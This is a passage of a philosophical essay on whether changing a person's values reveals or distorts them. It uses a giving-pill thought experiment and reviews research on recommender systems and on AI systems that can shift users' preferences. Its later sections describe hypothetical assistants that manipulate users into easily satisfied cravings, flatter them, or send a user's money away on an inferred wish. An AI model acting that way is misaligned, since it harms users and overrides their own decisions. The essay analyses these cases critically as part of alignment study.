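Even approval beforehand may cover less than it seems to. Suppose the pill raises Ana's gift to 20%, and she finds this easier than she expected. She begins to think that 20% was timid, and her ideal moves a quarter of the way from there to 100%, which takes it to 40%. She takes another pill to reach it, and her ideal moves a quarter of the remaining distance again. After n such shifts, her ideal is:

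ideal = 100 − 80 × 0.75ⁿ

Over four pills, Ana's giving rises to 20%, 40%, 55% and then 66% of her income. Each pill raises her giving to the ideal she holds when she takes it, so she approves of every step. After the fourth, she gives about $33,000 a year and lives on less than $17,000. Before the first pill, Ana wanted to keep some money for her mother, and she would have been horrified by this outcome. After ten shifts, her ideal would leave her about $2,250 a year to live on.

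At every stage, Ana would remove her remaining reluctance to give, so the removal test excludes that reluctance from her values. The revealing view then seems to imply that the first Ana already valued giving 66%, though she neither held nor professed that value. If her ideal had stayed at 20%, she would have needed only one pill, and the first Ana would have approved of the final result. But we can't tell from her agreeing to take that pill whether her ideal will stay at 20%.

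Drift of this kind isn't always bad. If Ana's ideal rises because she learns how much good her money does, the first Ana might also have accepted 40% after seeing the same evidence. There is less reason to accept the new figure if it rises because the pills have left her uneasy about keeping any money. Ideals can also drift downwards. The Russian's socialism might fade a little each year, as he makes small concessions that each seem sensible to him.

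*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post on an online rationality forum, explains why the morality someone ends up with is a poor basis for judging the process that produced it. People who revise their morality usually stop when it is consistent and they feel no urge to change it further. The result is stable, but it needn't be one they would have wanted at the start. Its example is someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. Dropping one of these values makes the task much easier, and the dropped value is unlikely to come back. If Ana stopped caring about her mother's old age at around 55%, nothing in her later outlook would prompt her to reconsider. One commenter observed that a person can keep making improvements to his life, then compare the result directly with where he started and find that he was better off before.

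Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that an agent which always chooses the best action by its own standards loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives a formal result on how far such changes can take an agent from its original goal if its choices are slightly less than perfect.

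Their agent can gain between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step, and it counts each step's value at a fraction γ of the value of the step before. The most it can hope for is therefore 1/(1 − γ). At the start, its plans are worth at most ε less than the best available. By step t, the value it can expect to lose from then on, judged by its original goal, may be as large as:

loss = min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

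This happens because a loss at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ as much when the agent looks ahead from the start, so a disaster far enough away still falls within the permitted error ε. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the agent begins within 1% of the best possible result, but it may be losing about 10% by step 23 and everything by step 45. Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount rates don't get steadily worse in this way. They keep doing what is best by their nearly correct standards, so they never change themselves into something they judge to be worse.

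These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, that nobody outside can correct it, and that its goal doesn't take self-modification itself into account. Ana can't rewrite herself that freely, her friends can object, and she cares what kind of person she becomes. Her drift also has a different cause, because each of her steps is right by the ideal she holds at the time. But she could still make the agent's mistake if she accepted the first pill without thinking about what she might want ten years later.

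### Three tests of approval

We can compare three tests for whether a change fits a person's values. The first requires her to approve of the result beforehand, and the second requires her to approve of it afterwards. The third requires her approval at both times and at each step in between.

| | Quitting smoking | Ana's pill | Religious conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Yes, if he wants to quit | Yes, for 20% | Often no |
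| After | Usually yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| At both times and at each step | Yes, if we ignore his cravings | Yes if her ideal stays at 20%, no if it drifts to 66% | Rarely |

Quitting smoking is the easiest case. A treatment that ends a man's craving for nicotine needn't alter how much he cares about his lungs, his children or his money, so he judges the change by much the same standards as before. Approval afterwards is therefore better evidence here than it was for Ana's pill. Yet he may fail the strictest test in the third week, when he badly wants a cigarette. We can pass him only if we say, as Parfit does, that addiction clouds judgement. That seems right, but it means we are doing more than counting approvals.

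Ana's pill resembles a case in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*. Hansel is easily distracted at work and wants to want to work, so he conditions himself until he does. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* suggests that most people would call his new desire authentic. He chose it in advance, and he now wants to do the work he had in mind. Ana can say the same if she stops at 20%. If she goes on to 66%, she approves of each step as she takes it and of the result afterwards, but before the change she had approved only of the beginning.

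The tests' results differ most in cases of religious conversion. Parfit cites the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis as an example of a great psychological break. The youth would probably have disliked the idea of becoming a poor friar, so the change fails the test of approval beforehand, although many people think it changed him for the better. A girl who grows up in a closed sect and later leaves it may once have been just as appalled by the idea of leaving. Both changes pass the test of approval afterwards, but so does the conversion of a recruit whom a sect has isolated and exhausted until he believes. A gradual convert who reads a book, attends a service and then starts to pray may approve of every step and end up somewhere his younger self would have rejected, much as Ana does at 66%.

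Franklin and colleagues suggest also considering how people want their preferences to form. This helps with the recruit, who would presumably have objected to the methods as well as the result. It helps less with St Francis, who as a youth might not have objected to prayer or illness as ways of being changed.

The strictest test is therefore useful as reassurance, because a change that passes it gives neither the earlier nor the later self much to object to. But failing it doesn't show that a change was bad or foreign to the person, since almost anyone who outgrows a narrow upbringing would fail it. Passing it also doesn't show that the change revealed values the person already had. Someone may approve of taking up the cello beforehand, at every lesson, and ten years later, but it would be odd to say that she loved the cello before she had heard one.

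### Choosing values that are not yet one's own

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard explains how someone can rationally work towards a value she doesn't yet grasp. A student might take a class to learn to love classical music. She wouldn't need the class if she already loved the music, but she would have no reason to listen closely if she only wanted an easy grade. Callard says the student acts on a third kind of reason, which she knows is incomplete. She has a dim idea that the music is worth loving and expects to understand why only later. Meanwhile she may need cruder motives, such as the grade, to keep her going.

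On this account, the student takes her standard for the change from the person she is trying to become, because she knows her present taste is defective. This gives the later self more authority than the test of approval beforehand does. The risk is that the sect's recruit may also think he is dimly glimpsing something valuable. Callard can answer that people may aspire to things that turn out not to be worth loving, but then, when both are sincere, only the value of what they aspire to distinguishes the student from the recruit.

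Ana could aspire in this sense if she spent time with people who give a lot, met some of the families her money helped, and raised her gift as she came to care about them. If she took the pill instead, she would wake up wanting to give 20% without having learned anything about why the poor deserve it.

Carlsmith reaches a related conclusion without assuming that there are values to be grasped. People have a tangle of desires, principles and habits, so an ideal adviser couldn't just correct their mistakes about how to achieve a single goal, as it could for a robot programmed with one. Different ways of idealising people may give different results. Carlsmith thinks some questions still have answers. It would be a mistake for him to spend his life eating bricks, for example, because none of his plausible ideal selves would do so. Where his ideal selves disagree, he has to decide which of them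 to trust, and even if they all agreed, he thinks he could still decide whether to follow them. One of his friends was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. In making such a choice, a person creates part of who they are rather than discovering it.

If no standard governs the choice, it may look arbitrary, like picking between two identical tins. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete answer, but notes that people do care which way these choices go. A defender of the revealing view can reply that many people's values are less tangled than he suggests. Someone with firm convictions has a lot to lose by treating every question about her values as open.

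If Carlsmith and Callard are right, "reveal" and "distort" describe only part of what happens when people change. Ana has some settled attitudes that a change could uncover or misrepresent. If accurate accounts from a charity raise her gift to $2,000, they reveal a concern that her false belief had hidden. If a faulty pill made her send the money to a political party she despises, it would distort what she cares about. Between 2% and 20%, though, the creating view may be right, in which case neither word fits what the pill does. Change does reveal something to Callard's music student, but it is the worth of the music, which she learns by becoming someone who can hear it.

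## What happens when software serves what people wish they wanted?

A company faces a choice like the one posed by Ana's imaginary pill whenever it designs a recommender system, which is software that picks the next post, video or article to show a user. Ana's news app, for example, could open with a celebrity's divorce, which she would tap at once, or with a report on rural clinics, which she thinks she ought to read. Researchers can build both versions and compare people's experiences with them.

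Unlike the pill, the app changes what Ana sees but not her desires, at least at first. Experiments with recommender systems can therefore show how people fare when software follows their ideals, but not directly whether the desires it ignores were part of those people's values.

### Learning from clicks or from answers

A system trained on clicks learns from what users do, and they produce this data just by using the app. For each post, the system estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of behaviour this way in April 2023, including lingering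 on a tweet for at least two minutes.

A system trained on wishes predicts how a user would answer a question about a post. The company must first ask users that question, and it gets far fewer answers than clicks, so the system has much less data to learn from. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a company that wanted to respect users' second-order desires could hardly avoid asking about them, because nobody can infer such desires from behaviour. Many companies combine answers with clicks, and clicks still dominate.

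The wording of the question matters too. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using survey answers to rank Facebook's short videos, and claims gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asked users, "How well does this video match your interests?" Ana might give a video about the divorce full marks and still wish the subject bored her. Her answers might correct for taps she made without thinking, but Meta would learn little from them about her ideals.

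### Two parts of one user

A company that only wanted its users to be happy could still harm them by trusting their clicks. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

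In their model, an impulsive part and a reflective part share one user, who watches items one after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive part, and the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. Its interest survives each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v to it on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing to it. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The averages for one session are:

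items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the reflective part is interested, and the second covers the time after that, when only the impulsive part keeps the user there. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective part never opens the app.

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8 for Ana and a cookery app. She wants to watch five videos on average, and her results depend on how moreish they are:

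| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, Ana watches nearly three times as much and gets a tenth of the benefit. Just above 0.9, she quits the app. A company that took viewing time as a sign of happiness would think it was doing better until she left.

The company couldn't find its mistake from the length of her sessions, because she would also watch nine videos if they weren't moreish at all but held her reflective interest for longer, with q at 8/9. Her benefit would then be 18 instead of 6. The company could ask her afterwards how satisfied she was. If her satisfaction rose with session length and then fell, the videos would probably be both valuable and moreish.

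Making the videos as dull as possible wouldn't be the answer either. Suppose the more moreish ones are also somewhat better, so that v is 3 + p. Ana's benefit is then highest when p is about 0.55, although she watches more than one video that she will regret. (A company could cut regretted viewing to zero by driving everyone away.)

Kleinberg and colleagues say that they side with the reflective part of Ana, but their model doesn't prove that this part is the real Ana. Each item also has a value for the impulsive part, but in the model this value determines only whether she keeps watching and doesn't count toward her benefit. If the videos she watched after losing interest gave her pleasure worth 1 each, and we counted it, watching them would leave her no worse off. Whether they do please her is a factual question, and the evidence that people can want things without liking them is a reason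 not to assume they do.

### Articles people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether people feel better off when software follows their ideals. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, then used the answers to train a separate set of models for each kind of preference. In the main study, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles by how likely they were to read them now or save them for later. The models used these ratings to predict which of ten other articles each person would actually most want to read, and which they would ideally most want to read. Each participant then received one of these two recommendations or a random one.

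Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one. Whatever they chose, they all read the recommended article, so that the researchers could compare everyone's reactions. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model picked different articles. The figures in all but the first and last rows are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
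|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The models for ideal preferences were more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the models for actual preferences were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People were less willing to read the articles recommended by the ideal-preference models and enjoyed them less, but thought they had gained more from them. Both kinds of recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

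The "actual" preferences in this study are also self-reported, since the models were trained on what people said they would actually want, not on what they clicked on in ordinary life. The articles chosen to fit those wants may also have been only weakly tempting. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the models on the first group, the article chosen to fit people's ideals scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than its rival on how much they would ideally want to read it. The article chosen to fit their actual wants scored only about 4 points higher than its rival on how much they would actually want to read it. A large company with years of click data could probably find something harder to resist, and the gap in clicks might then be wider than 12 percentage points.

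One result suggests that such a system might eventually change people's tastes. Among participants who turned down the recommended article but read it anyway, those given an ideal recommendation said they were slightly more likely, by 0.27 of a point, to read similar articles in future. The researchers hadn't predicted this, so it needs confirming. If it is confirmed, a feed of ideal recommendations could slowly have some of the effect on Ana's reading that the pill would have on her giving.

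### What people said about their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. For comparison, the extension also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

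The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets usually vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked, so their use of the site did not match their answers about political tweets.

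The researchers then simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the twenty or so they had rated. It was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as Twitter's ranking did. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. These results may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and nobody used the simulated feeds.

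The third feed followed what people said they wanted to see, which may differ from what they think they ought to see. Many people who skip their opponents' tweets would probably agree that citizens should hear both sides. So a company that stops relying on clicks still has to choose between serving people's stated wants and serving their ideals.

A later study complicates the contrast between worthy ideals and unworthy clicks. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect these values in posts. They then compared how users ranked the values with how strongly the values featured in the posts, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Posts from accounts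 people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30), whereas posts X promoted went slightly against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a repeat of the study found a slight positive match for Republicans.

People's likes and reposts also matched their stated values, but their replies hardly did, and for Democrats the figure for replies was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that X shows them more such posts because it gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people. If it is right, the replies may not be lapses. A woman who argues with a post mocking refugees is acting on her concern for refugees, but the ranking counts her reply as a reason to show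 her more posts like it.

### Feeds and assistants that take instructions

Recent systems let people describe what they want in advance. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reordered people's own feeds on X by the values they said mattered to them. The new order had almost nothing in common with the old one. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell which of two feeds followed their values, though this became harder when they had adjusted several values at once. The experiments tested whether people recognised the feed and didn't establish whether it benefited them.

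People may also need help saying what they want. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a tool that builds feeds on the social network Bluesky from users' plain-language instructions. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, found that people preferred feeds based on an interview about their wishes to feeds based on descriptions they wrote alone. This suggests that some complaints about feeds built on stated wishes arise because people stated their wishes hastily.

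Stating goals better doesn't necessarily lead people to act on them. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), 543 people each set personal goals with one of five chatbots. Guidance and feedback helped them form better goals and plans, but didn't make them feel more committed to the goals or more inclined to act on them. This kind of chatbot would offer little to Ana, whose goal is already precise.

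### Is satisfaction separate evidence?

People in the 2023 experiment felt better off when software followed their ideals, but this is probably only weak evidence for the revealing view. Someone who believes that she ought to read about pensions will probably also believe that reading about them did her good, so the same belief would produce both her ideal and her satisfaction.

Participants in the main study never stated their ideals, which the models predicted, so they can't just have been trying to agree with an earlier answer. They could still have applied the same standard on both occasions. Enjoyment is probably the measure that depends least on that standard, and participants enjoyed the other articles more. People's willingness to pay more for the worthier service is weak evidence, because the difference was 35 cents a month and nobody had to pay.

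People also seem to largely share this standard. In the first group, the researchers compared recommending an article chosen for each person with recommending everyone the single article that scored highest on average. Choosing for each person raised how much people actually wanted to read the article by 6.6 points, but how much they ideally wanted to read it by only 3.2. This could be because people report what respectable readers are supposed to like, or because financial advice is useful to nearly everyone.

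In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants chose between ordinary chat assistant replies and replies from models that researchers had retrained so that users would treat them less as oracles on personal questions. The default group chose the retrained models' replies 46% of the time, while a group told to judge with self-discovery in mind chose them 53% of the time. The difference is small, but it reversed which replies people chose more often, and only the standpoint from which they judged had changed. A company could therefore get whichever answer it wanted by choosing what to remind people of before asking.

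Just asking people later doesn't help much either. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed people for two weeks and collected their immediate and delayed opinions of a chat assistant's answers. When people revised an opinion, the researchers couldn't fully tell whether the cause was better judgement or changed expectations.

Better evidence would be a result that holding the ideal can't produce by itself. Researchers could give the pensions article to people who don't think they ought to read it, and see whether they feel better off too. They could also check a year later whether the article's readers had saved more. For Ana, the assistant could put reports on rural clinics in her breakfast app for three months and then look at her standing order. If she rated every report as time well spent but her gift stayed at $1,000, her ratings would add little to what the assistant already knew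 from her stated 20%.

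## What should an AI optimise when the person would choose to change?

Suppose Ana's assistant has collected all the evidence it reasonably can. She has said yes to the pill in several moods and turned down the one that would only end her guilt. The assistant could now help her change, by getting her the pill or setting up a plan for giving more. Or it could send the $9,000 to the poor tonight, on the grounds that she would send it herself if she had already changed. The second option needs a much stronger premise than the first, but it is easy to mistake a case for the first for a case for the second.

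### Helping her change and acting as if she had

To justify helping Ana, the assistant needs to know that she wants the change, understands it and isn't under pressure, but it doesn't need a theory of her true values. Even someone who thinks the pill would replace her values can accept this, because people are generally free to replace their values, as converts do.

The assistant can justify sending the money only if her reluctance is no part of her values, as the argument concludes, her remaining values favour the gift, and it may spend her money on the basis of those values without waiting for her decision. Her "yes" to the pill doesn't support the last condition, because she can want to change without wanting the assistant to act as if she already had.

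Ana wouldn't miss the money much after taking the pill. If the assistant sends the $9,000 while she still cares about it, she loses money she values without becoming any more generous. If her "yes" meant little, offering help does no harm because she can decline, but if the assistant sends the $9,000, she may never get it back. The assistant would also spoil its own evidence, because once it decides what she gives, her bank statement no longer shows what she would choose.

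Acting on a change that hasn't happened is less objectionable when it only means holding back, as when an AI declines to help Fred kill Steve. It may also be the best anyone can do if Ana falls into a coma and someone has to decide what to do with her money. If she tells the assistant to behave as though she had taken the pill, the assistant is following an instruction that she can withdraw.

### When the AI can change the standard

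An assistant that helps Ana change also alters the preferences by which she will judge its help. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out a mathematical framework for this problem.

In the usual model, an AI takes an action a in a situation s, which leads to a new situation, and a fixed reward function R scores each step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects a person's judgement of the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It can change from one step to the next, and the AI's actions can change it. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores from the same person at different times. The total is:

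score = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Calculating this total requires choosing which θ to use at each step. If one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI judges each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, it does best to convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Most of us would say that the converted Bob is a bad judge. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same mathematics could describe influence that seems welcome. The AI might take Bob running, for example, which he hates the first time and loves from then on. We therefore can't tell from the scores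 alone whether to trust Bob's judgment from before the change or after it.

### Eight targets for Ana

Suppose Ana's assistant has three options, with invented scores:

| | By her present conduct | By her avowed ideals | By her later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Change her as she asks | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Make her crave something cheap | 1 | 1 | 50 |

Each of the first two columns applies a single standard to all three options. The last column uses the later Ana's own judgment, and each option produces a different later Ana. If the assistant leaves her alone, she is still giving 2% in ten years and likes herself less for it. If it changes her as she asks, she is pleased. If it instead gives her a craving for the sound of a particular bell, which it can ring all day for free, she is ecstatic.

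Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets, which differ in whose standard they use. For Ana they give these results:

| Target | Whose standard counts | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Ana before it acts | Leaves her alone (conduct) or changes her as she asks (ideals) |
| Final reward | Ana at the end | Gives her the craving |
| Real-time reward | Ana at each moment | Gives her the craving, unless the period is short |
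| Myopic reward | Ana now, ignoring later effects | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have become without it | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana at each moment, with no influence on how her standards develop | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every Ana she could become, none of whom may lose | Leaves her alone |

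The framework gives a person one reward function at a time, but Ana starts with two candidates, her conduct and her ideals. Except in the first row, the table uses her conduct as her present standard and assumes that it wouldn't have changed by itself. If her ideals were the standard instead, the myopic and natural shifts targets would favour the change she asks for.

For real-time reward, suppose the scores are yearly, and that Ana's conduct sets the standard in the first year and her later self sets it afterwards. Over one year, leaving her alone scores highest, with 10. Over two years, leaving her alone totals 12, the change she asks for 26, and the craving 51. The craving takes the lead about ten weeks into the second year, and the change never leads. If her ideals set the standard in the first year instead, the change leads for a while, but the craving overtakes it about 19 weeks into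 the second.

ParetoUD (UD stands for unambiguous desirability) is the most cautious proposal. It allows a policy only if every standard the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The change Ana asks for raises her score from 5 to 12 judged by her ideals and from 2 to 20 judged by her later self, but lowers it from 10 to 6 judged by her conduct, so the rule forbids it. The rule also forbids the craving, so the AI can only leave her alone.

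If conduct counts as a standard, this rule will block most of the changes people want help with, because people who need help to change usually have habits that favour staying as they are. If we drop the first column, the change passes and the craving still fails, since it scores 1 instead of 5 by her ideals. The rule therefore gives a sensible answer only after we have settled the original dispute, which is whether Ana's conduct is one of her standards.

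### A reason to make people easier to please

In his 2008 essay *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky describes an AI with a similar reason to give its programmer a craving. The programmer has tried to make the AI do what he wants. It scores 20 points if he weakly wants X and has 20 units of it, and 60 points if he strongly wants Y and has 30 units of it. It scores nothing for giving him X when he wants Y, or Y when he wants X. If X is hard to obtain and Y is iron atoms, the AI will make him strongly want iron and then produce a lot of it.

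Yudkowsky considers three patches. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it still has a reason to make him want something it is almost certain to get. If it may not modify him at all, it can't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If its designers forbid particular ways of modifying him, it has a reason to look for ways they forgot. He concludes that the goal itself is wrong, since people don't think a future is good merely because its inhabitants will want what it contains.

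He compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, the first works out the sum. The second works out what it will display, so any answer it gives is correct. An assistant that aims for Ana's later approval is like the second calculator, because it can make almost any use of the $9,000 correct by changing her until she approves.

One commenter objected that people do make their own desires easier to satisfy, for example by studying ascetic philosophies, and that many would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that such people change only what they want as a means and keep their ultimate values. That seems right about the juice, but an ascetic may come to care less about comfort itself. A better reply is that the ascetic thinks a simple life is better before he starts, whereas the programmer has no such opinion about iron. Ana's pill also fits an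 opinion she already holds, while the bell, like the iron, fits no prior opinion.

The problem also arises in existing systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Chat assistants are usually trained by having people compare answers after reading them, which is more like final reward and may help explain why assistants flatter people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes her, and she ends up content with fast food. Ana's assistant could do the same without a pill or a bell, just by telling her, warmly and often, that she already does more than most people.

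### What the remedies cost

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the AI should try to get more of what the programmer wants while treating his wants as fixed. This is roughly the initial-reward target. It removes the direct reward for changing a person's wants, but it can also trap the person in their initial wants. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, and he later begins to doubt the theories, the AI will try to persuade him to believe them again.

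The AI may even change a person to serve his old preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. Judged by his original preferences, the assistant should keep him a poet indefinitely, however miserable he is.

A third commenter asked whether an AI should act on people's earlier preferences if somebody reprogrammed everyone to enjoy murder. A fourth said it should, and that he wouldn't take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. The third pointed out that a man born in 1800 could have refused to hear arguments against slavery in the same way. An AI that acted on people's earlier preferences would protect us from the reprogramming, but it might also have preserved the man's opinion of slavery.

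Designers could instead limit how far ahead the AI plans. A system that looks only a day ahead has no incentive to start a campaign that pays off after a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for a simple class of cases, in which the AI can change a person permanently, and only once. If she would then give higher scores on average than she ever could unchanged, a system that scores each moment by the standard she holds at that moment will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. But a system with a short horizon also ignores slow damage, such as the trust that clickbait loses over time, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. A one-day limit would protect Ana from a long campaign against her ideal, but not from flattery that works tonight, and it would make her assistant little use for any plan that took months.

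Judging the AI by the standards Ana would have developed without it avoids rewarding it for changing her standards. It also gives up any improvement the AI could have helped her make, which is a serious loss in teaching or therapy, where changing people is often the purpose. These difficulties arise even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every reward function Ana could have and how each action would affect her.

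We could also restrict how the AI influences people. Franklin and colleagues cite a draft of the European Union's AI Act that would ban subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and harm them. They also cite an argument that such techniques violate autonomy because a person can't understand why she has the resulting preference. Ana might welcome accurate accounts and reminders but rule out flattery, though any such list could still have the loopholes Yudkowsky warns about. The reward functions in the 2024 framework also can't directly express a wish to change in one way and not another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to the next, so that Ana could score a pill she asked for high and a craving she didn't ask for low.

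### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, because people form them partly through interaction, including with machines. They object that doing nothing always passes ParetoUD, so an AI following the rule would often do nothing. They would instead have the AI optimise a person's well-being over time, which it can only estimate, and they limit how it may pursue that goal.

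They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The AI shouldn't create too much conflict between these layers. Ana's assistant could reduce the conflict by raising her gift or by lowering her ideal, so this condition favours neither. The person must also be reasonably satisfied when she looks back from the end. This second condition has the same weakness as final reward, because the Ana who craves the bell would be very satisfied.

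The craving has to fail on another condition, a limit on how far the AI may move her. Kanwal and Tran compare her preferences at each time with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention, and add up the distances:

influence = Σₜ distance(θₜ with the AI, θₜ under the baseline)

The total must stay within a budget, and each distance must stay below a cap. The cap limits how far a person can move from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. Suppose Ana would always want to give 2% of her income without the AI, and we measure her distance from that baseline once a year, in percentage points. With a cap of 5 points, she could never go above 7%, however slowly she got there, because each distance is measured from the baseline and not from the year before. A budget of 90 points would run out after five years at 20%, even if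 she had stopped changing in the first year. Measuring how far she moves each year would fix this.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. If Ana's baseline were a year of conversations with a thoughtful friend who gives a lot, she might move to 20% without using any of the budget. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's current path involves addiction or violence.

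The last two conditions protect her judgement. The AI may not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Telling Ana that most charities are frauds would violate the first condition, and sending away $9,000 on a guess about what she wants would probably violate the second.

### Conduct, ideals or something better informed

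These limits restrict how an AI may influence Ana, but it still needs some idea of what to do for her. The case for going by what she does, rather than by her stated ideal, is stronger than she would admit. Stating an ideal takes little effort, and she may have adopted hers to please her friends. Her habits may also reflect things she knows but couldn't easily explain, such as how badly she sleeps when her savings run low.

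The AI has to guess why she gives 2%, because many explanations fit her behaviour equally well. It will also make it easier for her to repeat whatever she does out of laziness. This can do real damage on a large scale. If a company trains a hiring system on the decisions of prejudiced managers, the system may repeat their prejudice in a thousand firms, and later systems may then learn from its decisions.

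If an assistant serves Ana's stated ideals, she can see what it is aiming for and correct it. She can tell it that 20% is wrong, but she might never notice a mistaken inference from ten years of bank statements. However, people's ideals are usually too simple to act on literally, and Ana's leaves out her mother. The policy would also penalise people who state grand ideals. Ana would lose $9,000, while a colleague who cares about the poor just as much but never says so would keep his money.

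Extrapolation, as in CEV, is meant to correct both a person's conduct and her ideals. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, this can work when she would change her mind by learning or reasoning, since the AI can try to predict what she would conclude. But people also change by drifting, by practising something until they love it, or by deciding to live differently. In these cases, their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, and the AI has no obvious reason to favour them.

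Carroll and colleagues group CEV with the targets that privilege one standard, so someone has to choose that standard. One of Yudkowsky's commenters asked whether the AI should work out people's extrapolated wishes once or keep recalculating as people change. Calculating them once may hold everyone to the outlook they had at the time, while an AI that keeps recalculating can change its own target by changing people.

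### Weighing wishes about wishes

Stuart Armstrong, who helped to prove that favouring simpler explanations can't separate a person's values from her mistakes, would combine her standards instead of choosing one. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his research agenda, in which the AI does most of the inference and people supply the right assumptions.

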